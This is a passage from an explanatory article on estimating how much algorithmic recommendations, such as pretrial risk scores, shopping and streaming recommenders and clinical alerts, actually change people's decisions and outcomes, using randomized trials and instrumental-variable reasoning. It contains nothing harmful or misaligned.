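If 10% of cases are preventable and showing the PSA raises the use of cash bail among them by 20 percentage points, new crime falls by 2 percentage points. Changes in how the judge treats safe and risky arrestees don't affect crime, though they matter to the people who have to pay bail.

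Nobody can observe which group an individual belongs to, so Imai and colleagues estimate the groups' sizes by comparing people with similar records who received different decisions. For missed court dates in the interim data, they estimate that 67% of arrestees were in the safe group, 20% in the risky group and 13% in the preventable group. The 13% consists of 6% for whom bail of up to $1,000 would have been enough and 7% who would have needed more.

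In the final report, Danser and colleagues similarly estimate that only about 5% of arrestees respond to bail, meaning they would miss court or commit a new crime if given a signature bond but not if given, for example, low cash bail. The other 95% would behave the same way under either decision.

Randomizing the printout does not protect these estimates from confounding, because judges still chose who received cash bail. If they impose it on people who worry them for reasons missing from the records, bail will appear to deter less than it does, and the estimated preventable share will be too small. The 5% is therefore weaker evidence than the comparison of 28% with 27%.

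### What a null result can mean

If the 5% is roughly right, a good risk score could have produced the same null result. Among arrestees with a new-crime score of 5, showing the PSA reduced signature bonds by 13 points. If 5% of the people affected by that shift respond to bail, new crime would fall by about 0.65 points (13 × 5%). Detecting a drop that small from a starting rate of 27% would take more than 70,000 cases in each group. A score that picked out the responsive people could reduce new crime more, but even if it led judges to set cash bail for all of them, new crime could fall by at most 5 points.

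So the decision itself may matter too little for any advice about it to help. Danser and colleagues consider this one of the two most likely explanations, the other being that the advice was weak. Among arrestees who spent at least one day out of jail before their cases ended, the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly with the PSA's score for that risk.

The two explanations are linked because high scorers receive cash bail more often. If bail works well, it could lower their rate of missed court dates and make an accurate score look uninformative. If bail does little, it can't explain the flat rates, so they are better evidence against the score. They are still not conclusive, because high scorers who are released may be safer than those who stay in jail.

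A third possibility is that judges made little use of the advice. The final report shows only modest shifts in their decisions, and the clearest was toward bail of $500 or less, the mildest form of cash bail. That may be part of why time in jail did not change.

Each explanation calls for a different response. A county with a weak score could look for a better one, and a county whose judges disregard a good score could change how it presents the advice. If bail itself has little effect, the county would do better to look for other ways to get people back to court. An estimate of the effect of showing the recommendation isn't enough to distinguish these situations, so the trial also needed data on decisions, on unseen recommendations and on how outcomes varied with the score.

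### Cases, people or sites

Assigning each case separately means that the same judge decides cases with and without the PSA, so differences between judges cannot bias the comparison. But judges may apply what they learn from the PSA to cases where it is hidden, and those decisions would then not be truly unassisted.

Researchers can also randomize defendants rather than cases. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report on a sister trial in four Utah counties that provided the PSA for either all of a defendant's arrests or none of them, but judges still saw cases with and without it. The study covers 9,855 first arrests.

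Utah judges made these decisions from files without a live hearing, and the researchers obtained the same materials, including the officer's account. Adjustment can therefore more plausibly account for the judge's reasons, so estimates of how people respond to bail should be more trustworthy in Utah than in Dane County. The researchers also name a group that the earlier work assumed did not exist, the "backlash" cases in which a person is rearrested only if the judge imposes cash bail.

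The Utah judges were harsher than the PSA, whereas the Dane County judge was more lenient. In Utah, showing the PSA raised the share of arrestees released without cash bail from about 18% to 24%. The published figures imply that about 16% of arrestees were rearrested with the PSA hidden and 17% with it shown, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The PSA thus affected decisions differently in the two places, with no clear effect on crime in either.

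Randomly assigning decision-makers, as the Kenyan trial did, keeps some of them away from the tool altogether. Their decisions are closer to unassisted ones, although they can still talk to colleagues who use it. However, the two groups may differ in skill, and a court with three judges can't rely on chance to balance them.

Randomizing whole courts or hospitals also prevents conversations between colleagues from spreading the recommendations' influence to the comparison group, and it captures changes in how a workplace runs. But cases at the same site tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less information. Suppose 20 hospitals contribute 100 patients each, and differences between hospitals account for 2% of the variation in outcomes. The 2,000 patients then give only about as much precision as 670 would if patients were randomized individually.

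All of these designs can go wrong if people choose which cases to submit for randomization. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in 2025 in which 16 experienced software developers submitted 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. METR then began a larger trial with newer tools, but reported in February 2026 that 30% to 50% of the developers were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

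Randomization still made the two groups of submitted tasks comparable, so the estimate was valid for those tasks. But the missing tasks were probably the ones on which AI helped most, and METR concluded that its new results were likely to understate the benefit. Dane County did not have this problem because the clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and neither the judge nor the arrestee could keep a case out of the study. A hospital that lets doctors choose which patients to enrol in a trial of AI advice could easily have the same problem.

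## Recommendations the decision-maker would have chosen anyway

When the Dane County judge saw the PSA's recommendation, the final decision matched it in 75.5% of cases. That rate is a poor measure of the PSA's influence, because the judge's decision also matched the recommendation in 69.9% of the cases where it was hidden. The clerk's office had calculated the PSA for every case, so the half of the trial where it was hidden can be used to estimate how often the judge would agree without seeing it. The counts below come from the interim data that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed.

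| PSA recommendation | Judge agreed, PSA hidden | Judge agreed, PSA shown | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85.1%) | 543 of 613 (88.6%) | 3.4 |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | 8.3 |
| All cases | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) | 5.6 |

The overall difference of 5.6 points has a standard error of 2.0 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 9.5. Under monotone response, this difference is the share of cases in which seeing the PSA changed the decision. Dividing 5.6 by 75.5 gives 7.5%, so about one agreement in thirteen was due to the display. In the other twelve, the judge would have made the same decision anyway, but nobody can tell which agreements belong to which group.

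The display seems to have mattered more when the PSA recommended cash bail. About one in six of the judge's agreements with those recommendations was due to the display, compared with one in 26 for signature bond recommendations. The judge would have agreed with most signature bond recommendations anyway, so the display could change fewer of those decisions. But the difference between the two effects, 3.4 and 8.3 points, could be due to chance.

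Without assuming monotone response, we can read the 5.6 points only as a net change. For example, seeing the PSA might have moved the judge toward its recommendation in 10% of cases and away from it in 4.4%. The share moved toward it can't exceed 30.1%, because the judge agreed with the recommendation in the other 69.9% of cases without seeing it. So showing the PSA may account for up to two in five agreements.

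Baseline agreement can also be high without any shared insight. In the hidden cases, the judge chose a signature bond 75% of the time and the PSA recommended one 64% of the time. At those rates, the judge's decisions and the PSA's recommendations would match in 57% of cases even if they were unrelated.

### Response types

McLaughlin and Spiess describe influence in more detail by allowing an algorithm to stay silent on some cases. In their hiring example, a manager may receive advice to hire, advice to reject or no advice. For any one applicant, the manager's decisions in these three situations can form eight patterns, which they sort into four types:

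| Response type | If advised to reject | If given no advice | If advised to hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Ignore | Hire | Hire | Hire |
| Comply | Reject | Reject | Hire |
| Comply | Reject | Hire | Hire |
| Defy | Hire | Reject | Reject |
| Defy | Hire | Hire | Reject |
| Change | Hire | Reject | Hire |
| Change | Reject | Hire | Reject |

A type describes the manager's response to one applicant, so the same manager can comply on one case and ignore the advice on the next. Monotone response rules out the last four rows, and two variables describe the remaining types. The active decision, A, is what the manager would do without advice on this applicant. (An earlier formula used A for adherence.) The compliance indicator, C, is 1 if the manager would adopt whatever the system recommended and 0 if the manager would ignore it.

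A recommendation changes a manager's decision only when C = 1 and the manager's active decision differs from the recommendation, so compliance in this sense is not the same as influence. Advice to hire does not affect a manager with C = 1 who was going to hire the applicant anyway. A manager with C = 0 can also have a perfect adherence record if the advice always matches their active decisions.

This leads to a formula for the value of a recommendation rule, meaning the average outcome when people decide with its advice. Let τ = Y(1) − Y(0), the effect of hiring this applicant instead of rejecting them. Then

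E[Y] = E[Y(A)] + E[τ(1 − A)C · 1{R = 1}] − E[τAC · 1{R = 0}]

where 1{ } equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is the value of the active decisions. The second adds the effect of hiring for each applicant whom the advice moves from rejection to an offer. The third subtracts that effect for each applicant moved from an offer to rejection, so turning away someone who would have been a bad hire counts as a gain. Every other case drops out, however accurate the advice on it was.

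In Dane County, displaying the PSA may have changed few decisions. Under monotone response, the display moved about 30 cases per 1,000 into cash bail and 22 out of it. (The total is 52 instead of 56 because the group that saw the PSA happened to have slightly more signature bond recommendations, which the judge accepts more readily.) Suppose cash bail would prevent a new crime in 10% of the cases moved into it and 5% of those moved out. Showing the PSA would then prevent 3 crimes and allow 1.1, a net reduction of about 2 per 1,000 cases, regardless of how the PSA performed on the other 948.

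The formula also shows how accurate advice can do harm. If 100 applicants have the same test results and 70 of them would be good employees, an algorithm that uses only those results should recommend hiring them all, and it would be right 70% of the time. But a manager who has interviewed them might hire 75 unaided, including 68 of the good ones. Recommendations to hire could then change the decision only for the other 25, of whom 23 would be bad hires. Unless the manager follows them mainly for the two good applicants, the company would do better without the algorithm's recommendations.

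### Silence is not the same as no system

The active decision in this formula differs from the unassisted decision, which the manager would make if the company had no system. A system can affect decisions even when it gives no advice. If a hospital's software usually warns about dangerous drug combinations, a doctor may take the absence of a warning as reassurance and check less carefully. A system that handles routine cases may also leave people more time for the cases where it gives no advice. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore count the difference between active and unassisted decisions, whether a gain or a loss, as part of a system's effect.

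To measure what the system adds, a company must subtract the value of unassisted decisions, E[Y(D)] with no system in use, from the value of the rule. Subtracting the value of active decisions instead would credit the system only with the cases where its advice changed something. This would leave out, for example, a doctor's mistakes on cases where the software raised no warning.

In Dane County, whether the judge saw the PSA printout depended only on the case number. The judge therefore could not infer anything about the arrestee from a missing printout, whereas a judge might infer something when a system makes no recommendation.

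### Clicks on Amazon's recommendations

Online shops and streaming services face the same problem on a much larger scale. A shop can easily count clicks on its recommendations, but some customers would have found the same products by searching. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, use the term "convenience click" for a click that only saves the customer a search. Their example is a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat, but may well have wanted a hat already.

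The researchers had no access to Amazon's own experiments, so they used the browsing records of 2.1 million people who had installed a Microsoft toolbar and agreed to share their data. The records covered 23 million visits to Amazon product pages between September 2013 and May 2014, about 30% of which came through recommendations. The researchers found more than 4,000 cases in which a product's traffic suddenly rose to at least five times its usual level while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stayed fairly steady. The steady direct traffic suggested that the new visitors hadn't come with an interest in the recommended products, so the recommendations probably caused any extra clicks on those products.

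A hypothetical product normally gets 100 visits a week, which lead to 12 clicks on recommendations. A television appearance brings 1,000 extra visits and 30 extra clicks, so recommendations cause clicks on 3% of visits. At that rate, they cause 3 of the 12 clicks in an ordinary week, and the other 9 are convenience clicks. In the actual data, Sharma and colleagues estimated a rate of about 3% and concluded that at least 75% of the clicks would probably have happened without the recommendations.

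The estimate assumes that people who arrive during a spike respond to recommendations much as ordinary visitors do. If they are less curious about related products, the method understates the effect of recommendations. The researchers found that these visitors were, if anything, more interested than usual in the product's category. Requiring steady direct traffic also favoured recommended products that attracted little interest, which would lower the estimate, but dropping the requirement raised the rate only to about 4%. The study covers only one kind of recommendation, "Customers who bought this also bought", which Amazon did not tailor to the individual. It measures page visits, not purchases.

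*Split-door criterion* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2016), a later paper by the same researchers, introduced a method that doesn't need large spikes. The researchers searched the Amazon data for periods when visits to a product were statistically unrelated to direct visits to the product recommended beside it. If a cold spell, for example, had raised interest in both gloves and the hats recommended beside them, direct visits to the hats should have risen too. This method produced a more representative sample of products, and the share of clicks that would have happened anyway was between 50% and 80%, depending on the category. The wider range is probably the better guide to Amazon at the time.

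### Netflix's current recommender

Recommendation systems have improved a great deal since then. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) attribute about 80% of Netflix viewing to its recommendations. Most of the homepage is recommendations, so that figure mainly describes how people reach what they watch.

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimate how the recommendations affect viewing. They fitted a model of viewing choices to data from two million American users, then simulated other ways of filling the homepage. In the paper's June 2026 version, random recommendations would reduce by 16% the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. Recommending the most popular titles to everyone would reduce it by 12%, and a standard method from about ten years earlier by 4%.

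The 16% and the 80% measure different things. A viewer who would have watched another show without the current recommendations counts toward the 80%, but not as a loss in the 16%. The 16% is also relative to random recommendations, so it isn't the effect of removing the system.

A second result comes closer to baseline agreement. The researchers compared the chance that users watch a title recommended to them with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. They split the gap into three parts:

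| Part of the gap | Share |
|---|---|
| Selection: the chosen users were already more likely to watch | 51.3% |
| Exposure: a recommendation raises viewing even for an average user | 6.8% |
| Targeting: the chosen users respond more strongly than average | 41.9% |

The published figures imply that slightly over half of the viewing of recommended titles would have happened without the recommendation, and that the recommendation caused the rest, mostly because the system picks users who respond to it. The first share is near the lower end of the Amazon range, although the two studies measure different behaviour on different sites.

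These estimates assume that, once the model accounts for a user's history and the title, the remaining variation in what Netflix recommends is unrelated to what the user wants to watch. Zielnicki and colleagues tested the model against an experiment that randomly promoted some categories of titles, with about a million users in each group. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles correlated at 0.86 with the experiment's results. This is good evidence that the model predicts how people respond to changes on the homepage, though it doesn't directly test the 51.3% figure. The researchers worked for Netflix or were paid by it.

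### Ways to measure baseline agreement

Hiding recommendations at random is the most dependable way to learn what people would have decided without them, because it doesn't require a model of their reasons. However, it gives only averages, and these can be biased. If judges apply what they learned from a tool to cases where it is hidden, baseline agreement looks too high and the tool's influence too small. If they have come to depend on the tool and decide carelessly without it, its influence may look too large.

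The two groups must also be measured the same way. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Spotify withholds recommendations from a random group of users. Spotify counts streams for only minutes or hours after showing a recommendation, but for two days when it withholds one. Suppose 10% of users stream an album soon after seeing it recommended, and 12% of the group not shown the recommendation stream it within two days. Subtracting 12% from 10% suggests that the recommendation reduced streaming, even if 18% of those who saw it streamed the album within two days.

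Vlontzos and colleagues avoided the subtraction by training a model to predict both kinds of streaming and withholding recommendations from users who seemed likely to find the content themselves. This cut the number of recommendations shown by 7.1% with no significant loss of listening to the recommended content. They infer that about 93% of the original recommendations reached people who would not otherwise have discovered the content. But the 7.1% depends on the cutoff Spotify used for how likely a user was to find the content alone, so the experiment does not show how many recommendations were unnecessary.

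Another approach is to record a person's own judgment before showing the advice. This gives a baseline for each case, which a group with the advice hidden can't provide. *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, a 2024 experiment on advice from language models, used this design partly because people who see the advice together with the question may put in less effort, which can inflate their reliance on it.

But recording a judgment before seeing the advice can change how people treat it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's assessment immediately, while others had to enter a provisional diagnosis before seeing it. Those who made a provisional diagnosis were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, and rarely revised their diagnosis when the AI's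 assessment differed. A hospital that measured influence this way could greatly underestimate how much its software affects doctors who see the output from the start.

The first answer may also differ from a true unassisted decision. People may answer hastily because they know advice is coming, or take extra care because they know their answer is being recorded. Some experiments show advice only when it contradicts the first answer. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) did so after a preliminary study in which none of ten students changed a decision that the advice supported. This approach saves time, but participants learn that receiving no advice means the advice agrees with their answer.

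When neither method is possible, an analyst can predict the baseline from past decisions. A court could use records from before it adopted a risk score to model how its judges would have decided each new case. The model will leave out private information, and it will be wrong if the judges or the mix of cases have changed. Even a good model can give the wrong baseline if the analyst treats its best guess as certain. If judges release 80% of people with a certain record, the best guess for each of them is release. Counting those guesses as decisions would put baseline agreement with a release recommendation at 100% instead of 80%. In Dane County, where the display changed agreement by 5.6 points, a 20-point error would hide its influence.

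Past decisions made without the tool also don't show how people respond to its advice. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that these decisions can help estimate where people make mistakes, but not where they would follow the tool's advice.

A person's own recent behaviour can serve as a simpler baseline. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) studied people whose conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini included a recommendation for a brand they had not recently looked up or visited online. In the following week, 7.2% searched for the brand on Google, compared with 2.9% in similar earlier weeks. Taken at face value, these figures mean about 40% of the searches would have happened anyway.

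The true share could be higher, because people often ask about running watches when they are about to buy one, so their behaviour a few weeks earlier may understate their interest. Searches for similar brands that the assistant had not named rose by only 0.6 points, which suggests a general interest in shopping explains little of the increase. But the assistant may still have named a brand the person was already considering. Iannelli and Ai acknowledge only a randomized design could settle this. They work for Scrunch AI, the company that runs the measurement system they used.

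### When advice confirms a decision

Advice that changes no decision may still be useful, so judging a system only by the decisions it changes can understate its value. A convenience click saves the customer a search, and a doctor whose diagnosis the software supports may act sooner or with more confidence. If advice speeds up a decision without changing it, exclusion fails and McLaughlin and Spiess's formula misses the benefit. The effect of showing the advice still includes that benefit, and a trial could also record the time to treatment.

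People's impressions of these benefits are weaker evidence. Compared with radiologists who diagnosed first, those who saw the AI's assessment immediately were more inclined to feel that it had made them faster and more confident. Yet Fogliato and colleagues found that the two groups spent similar time on the task. Both groups used the AI, so the study can't show whether it saved time compared with working alone.

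Agreement between a decision-maker and an AI justifies extra confidence in their choice only if the agreement is informative. Suppose a doctor and a program each choose correctly between two diagnoses 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time (0.64 ÷ 0.68). If both rely on the same misleading test result, agreement adds much less. It also adds less if the doctor saw the program's answer first, because the doctor's opinion may then partly repeat that answer.

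Protection from blame is harder to count as a benefit of the advice. If a judge releases someone only because the PSA offers that protection, the PSA has changed the decision, and the measured effect of showing the PSA already includes the consequences. If the judge would have released the person anyway, the protection may be valuable to the judge, but it doesn't help the defendant or improve public safety.

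## Estimating the effect of following a recommendation

When chance determines who sees a recommendation, researchers can measure how much showing it changes outcomes and how much showing it changes decisions. Dividing the first by the second gives an estimate of the effect per changed decision.

Economists call the random display an instrument, meaning something that shifts a decision and has no other connection to the outcome. *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Imbens and Angrist, 1994) shows what can be estimated with an instrument when a treatment helps some people more than others. *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1996) examines each of the assumptions behind that result.

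### Deriving the ratio

Take only the cases in which a hospital's software recommends treatment (R = 1). Under exclusion, showing the recommendation can alter a patient's outcome only by altering the decision. Under monotone response, it can alter the decision only from no treatment to treatment. The display therefore changes a patient's outcome by Y(1) − Y(0) if it changes the decision, and by zero otherwise. Averaging over patients gives

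E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = (share of changed decisions) × (average of Y(1) − Y(0) among them)

The share of changed decisions is the rise in the treatment rate, so

effect per changed decision = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) ÷ (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0])

Suppose showing the recommendation raises treatment from 40% to 50% and good outcomes from 70.0% to 71.5%. The effect per changed decision is 1.5 ÷ 0.10, or 15 percentage points. Among 1,000 patients, showing the recommendation leads to 100 more treatments and 15 more good outcomes. The other 900 patients get the same treatment either way, so all 15 additional good outcomes must come from the 100 patients whose treatment changed.

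The doctors' private information doesn't bias this estimate, because both parts of the ratio compare randomly assigned groups rather than treated patients with untreated ones. But as Angrist and colleagues point out, without exclusion and monotone response, the ratio is only one effect of showing the recommendation divided by another, not the average effect of treatment for any group of patients.

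### Whom the estimate describes

The 15-point estimate applies only to the 100 patients whose treatment the display changed. Doctors leave 500 patients untreated whether or not they see the recommendation, so the hospital never observes how those patients do with treatment. Its records would look the same whether treatment would cure or harm them all. The estimate therefore can't justify a rule that doctors must always follow the software.

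Researchers can still put bounds on the average effect of treatment for everyone. Suppose 300 of the 400 patients whom doctors treat with or without the display have good outcomes, as do 350 of the 500 whom they never treat. Without treatment, the 400 would have between 0 and 400 good outcomes, so treatment adds between −100 and 300. By the same reasoning, treating the 500 would add between −350 and 150. Including the 15 good outcomes added by treatment where the display changed the decision, treating all 1,000 patients instead of none would add between −435 and 465. This range is 90 percentage points wide because the display left 90% of decisions unchanged.

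Some economists and statisticians doubt that an average for such an obscure group is useful. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, quotes the economist Angus Deaton, who found it "hard to make any sense of" the idea. Imbens compares such an average to the result of a medical trial that enrolled only men. A researcher interested in everyone should still report the result for men and state the limitation, although men are easier to identify than the members of this group.

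The objection is weaker for advice than for most instruments because, under the exclusion assumption, advice affects outcomes only by changing decisions. A doctor may also know when the advice has changed hers. If she was going to withhold the drug and is now about to prescribe it because of the software, the 15-point figure is more relevant to her patient than an average over all patients.

Wang and Baiocchi give a formula for describing, on average, the 100 patients whose treatment the recommendation changed, even though nobody can identify them individually. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 patients are over 65. In the group with the recommendation hidden, 70% of the treated patients are over 65, which implies that 280 of the 400 patients treated either way are over 65. In the group with it shown, 30% of the untreated patients are over 65, which implies 150 of the 500 never treated. That leaves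 70 patients over 65 among the 100 whose treatment changed. The software is mostly changing the treatment of older patients, so its developer should check that it is accurate for them.

The estimate is also imprecise when the recommendation changes few decisions. With 1,000 patients in each group, the 1.5-point effect of showing the recommendation has a margin of error of about 4 points. Dividing by 0.10, the share of decisions changed, multiplies both numbers by ten, so the 95% confidence interval for the effect per changed decision runs from −25 to 55 points. With 10,000 patients in each group, it runs from about 2 to 28. Halving the share of changed decisions would roughly quadruple the number of patients needed for the same precision. If that share might be close to zero, the usual confidence interval also becomes unreliable, a problem economists call a weak instrument.

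### Opposite recommendations

The software might also recommend against treatment for another 1,000 patients. Suppose showing this advice lowers their treatment rate from 60% to 52%, and the 80 patients who avoid treatment are 10 points more likely to do well as a result. The advice is now helping both groups:

| Recommendation | Change in treatment | Change in agreement | Change in good outcomes |
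|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | +10 points | +10 points | +1.5 points |
| Don't treat | −8 points | +8 points | +0.8 points |
| All cases | +1 point | +9 points | +1.15 points |

An analyst who pooled the cases and divided the difference in outcomes by the change in treatment would get an effect of 115 points, which is impossible because no treatment can raise a probability by more than 100 points. In the interim Dane County data, providing the PSA increased the use of cash bail by only 0.4 points overall, because shifts in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Dividing by that figure would multiply any difference in outcomes, including one due to chance, by about 250.

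Pooling can also hide an effect. Imbens and Angrist show that the difference in outcomes can be zero even when treatment helps everyone, because the gains of people who move into treatment offset the losses of people who move out.

If the hospital records recommendations even when it hides them, an analyst can avoid this by calculating a separate ratio for each type of recommendation. Wang and Baiocchi instead divide by the change in agreement. In the example, this gives 1.15 ÷ 0.09, or 12.8 points, which is the average of 15 and 10 weighted by the number of changed decisions. This average is a sensible summary of the software, but separate ratios are still worth reporting because advice to treat might help while advice to withhold treatment does harm.

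### Effects among people who yield

Wang and Baiocchi sort decisions into four "concordance classes", which resemble McLaughlin and Spiess's response types:

| Class | Agrees with the recommendation when hidden | Agrees when shown |
|---|---|---|
| Always aligned | Yes | Yes |
| Never aligned | No | No |
| Yielding | No | Yes |
| Contrarian | Yes | No |

If no decisions are contrarian, the agreement ratio gives the average effect among yielding decisions.

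A decision's class can depend on the person's experience with the tool, so Wang and Baiocchi define two versions of this effect. The first compares people seeing their first recommendation with people who have never seen one, and the second compares people who have seen one on every case so far with that same group. Estimating each version requires its own randomized groups, which a trial that mixes shown and hidden cases for the same doctor doesn't provide.

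The two versions can differ a lot. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time and new users yield to it whether or not it is right. Yielding then corrects a mistake in 80% of cases and creates one in 20%, a net gain of 60 points in correct decisions. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people gradually learn when to trust the tool. If the share of yielding decisions rises from 20% to 26% as they learn, the later effect is about 85 points under the model's formula, because people choose better when to yield even though the tool hasn't improved.

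### When advice affects more than the decision

In the example of the 1,000 patients for whom the software recommends treatment, showing the recommendation might also speed up care for the 400 whom doctors would have treated anyway. If faster care produces 10 more good outcomes among them, it adds 1 point to the overall rate. Only 0.5 of the 1.5 points then comes from changed decisions, so the true effect per changed decision is 5 points instead of 15.

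| Patients | Good outcomes, hidden | Good outcomes, shown, if exclusion holds | Good outcomes, shown, if care also speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated either way (400) | 300 | 300 | 310 |
| Treated only if shown (100) | 50 | 65 | 55 |
| Untreated either way (500) | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| All (1,000) | 700 | 715 | 715 |

The hospital's records of treatment and outcomes are identical in the two situations. In both, 365 of the 500 treated patients do well, and once doctors have seen the recommendation, nobody can tell which patients belong to the 400 and which to the 100. A benefit of only 2.5 points to the 400 triples the estimate, because the ratio divides their total benefit by 100 patients instead of 400.

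Advice can speed up care or change what patients hear. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that it can also change how much effort people make. A warning might lead a nurse to check on a patient more often even if the doctor doesn't prescribe anything. If reading the advice delays care, the bias can be in the opposite direction.

A different error arises if software prompts doctors to record treatments they would otherwise have given without recording, because the recorded treatment rate then rises more than the actual rate. Suppose 4 of the 10 points in the example came only from better record-keeping. The display would then have changed 6% of decisions, and the effect per changed decision would be 25 points.

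Jones, in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, argues that the exclusion restriction is often likely to fail among people whose decision the instrument doesn't change. With advice, most cases usually fall into this group.

### A computer reminder for flu shots

In an early trial of computer advice from 1978 to 1980, an American clinic randomly chose which doctors would receive a computer-generated reminder when a patient with an appointment was eligible for a flu shot. Hirano, Imbens and colleagues (2000), in *Assessing the effect of an influenza vaccine in an encouragement design*, reanalysed the records of 2,893 patients from 1980, a year with a severe flu epidemic. Reminders raised the vaccination rate from 19.0% to 30.7%, and the rate of hospitalization for respiratory problems fell from 9.2% to 7.8%.

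Dividing the change in hospitalization by the change in vaccination suggests that the vaccine lowered the risk of hospitalization by about 12 percentage points among patients who got it because of the reminder. Imbens estimates a reduction of 12.5 points from a slightly smaller set of the same records, with a standard error of 9.0, so the data are also compatible with no benefit. For the average patient, his bounds on the effect range from a 24-point reduction in risk to a 64-point increase.

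But a doctor who saw the reminder might also have vaccinated patients earlier or advised them on avoiding infection. Hirano and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model four times, each time allowing the reminder to affect different patients directly:

| Patients whom the reminder may affect directly | Vaccine's estimated effect on hospitalization among changed decisions | Standard deviation |
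|---|---|---|
| None (exclusion holds) | −8.2 points | 6.8 |
| Those vaccinated either way | −3.7 points | 7.8 |
| Those unvaccinated either way | −19.6 points | 14.7 |
| Both | −16.8 points | 16.1 |

(The first row differs from the simple ratio partly because the model rules out impossible values, such as a negative rate of hospitalization.)

The researchers find the second row the most plausible. Patients who would get the vaccine anyway tended to be older and to have lung disease, so a reminder could easily prompt their doctors to take other precautions too. Doctors who saw no need to vaccinate a patient probably wouldn't have taken those precautions either. In the second row, reminders lowered hospitalization by 5.3 points among patients who would be vaccinated either way. These patients made up 19% of the total, so they account for about 1.0 of the 1.4 points by which reminders reduced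 hospitalization overall, much as in the invented example.

These estimates are too uncertain to show that the vaccine had little effect. They also depend on the model's assumptions, and the researchers didn't know which patients shared a doctor, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. But the estimates undermine the original investigators' conclusion that greater use of the vaccine was the most likely explanation for the drop in hospitalization. A clinic deciding whether to send reminders needs only the effect of the reminder itself, which stays between 0.9 and 1.4 points in all four versions.

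### When people react against the advice

Monotone response is plausible for the flu reminder, because few doctors would withhold a shot because a computer suggested it. Imbens defends the assumption more generally where the instrument works as an incentive and people don't respond by doing the opposite of what it encourages.

However, advice also gives people information, which can reasonably lead them away from the recommended action. Suppose software displays a patient's risk and recommends treatment whenever it exceeds 50%. A doctor who had guessed 90% and was about to treat might see 55% and sensibly decide to wait, even though the software recommends treatment.

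If the display rarely moves patients out of the recommended treatment, the error is limited. Suppose it moves 12% of patients into treatment and 2% out of it, so treatment rises by 10 points, and the ratio gives an effect of 15 points. If treatment makes no difference to the 2%, the true effect among the 12% is 12.5 points. If treatment would have raised the 2%'s chance of a good outcome by 30 points, the true effect among the 12% is 17.5 points. The ratio is off by 2.5 points in either case. The error could be much larger if the display moved nearly as many patients out of treatment as into it.

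The monotonicity assumption is least plausible when different people decide the two groups of cases. Imbens and Angrist give the example of two officials who screen randomly assigned applicants to a social programme. Monotonicity would require the more lenient official to admit everyone the stricter one would, which is unlikely if they weigh several criteria. The same problem would arise if a hospital randomly assigned patients to a doctor with the software or a colleague without it, and treated the difference between their decisions as the software's influence.

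### Checking the assumptions

The data can sometimes show that an assumption is false. If exclusion and monotone response hold and the software recommends treatment, showing the recommendation can only add patients to the treated group, so neither the share of all patients who are treated and do well nor the share who are treated and do badly can fall. If the outcome is either good or bad, showing the recommendation also can't change the share of good outcomes by more than it changes the share of patients treated. Imbens notes that the flu data slightly violate one such condition, though by no more than chance could explain. Passing these checks is only weak evidence that the assumptions hold, since both versions of the hospital example pass them.

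A more informative check uses cases in which showing the recommendation could hardly have changed the decision. If doctors treat 99% of the most severely ill patients with or without the recommendation, and showing it still improves those patients' outcomes by 3 points, most of the improvement must have come from something other than a change in whether they were treated. This direct effect might differ in milder cases, so the check can reveal a problem but can't give the exact correction.

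Analysts can also calculate how the estimate changes as they relax exclusion. The corrected effect per changed decision is

(effect of showing − direct effect) ÷ (share of changed decisions)

where the direct effect is the part of the change in average outcomes that doesn't come from changed decisions. In the hospital example, anyone who believes that this lies between 0 and 1 point should put the effect per changed decision between 5 and 15 points. A direct effect of 1.5 points, or 3.75 points for each of the 400 patients treated either way, would be enough to explain the entire result. Doctors who know how much faster care tends to help can judge whether that is realistic. For a more detailed analysis, Stan's *Instrumental Variables Analysis of Randomized Experiments with One-Sided Noncompliance*, a guide for users of the statistical software Stan, supplies code for fitting a model with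 and without exclusion. It covers the simpler case in which nobody in the comparison group can get the treatment.

More detailed records make it easier to see what the advice changed. A hospital could record the time of treatment, the dose, any extra monitoring and what the doctor told the patient, and it could take treatment data from the pharmacy instead of the doctor's notes. Suppose showing a recommendation raises the share of patients treated within an hour by 25 points and the share treated at all by 10. Then it must have sped up care for some patients who would have been treated anyway, and they make up at least 15% of all patients.

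Even so, the hospital couldn't tell from this trial alone how much of the benefit came from faster treatment and how much from additional treatment. Randomizing only whether the alert is displayed provides one comparison of outcomes, which isn't enough to estimate two effects. The hospital would also need outside evidence on the value of speed, or a second source of random variation, such as randomly delaying some alerts.

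## Randomizing what the recommendation says

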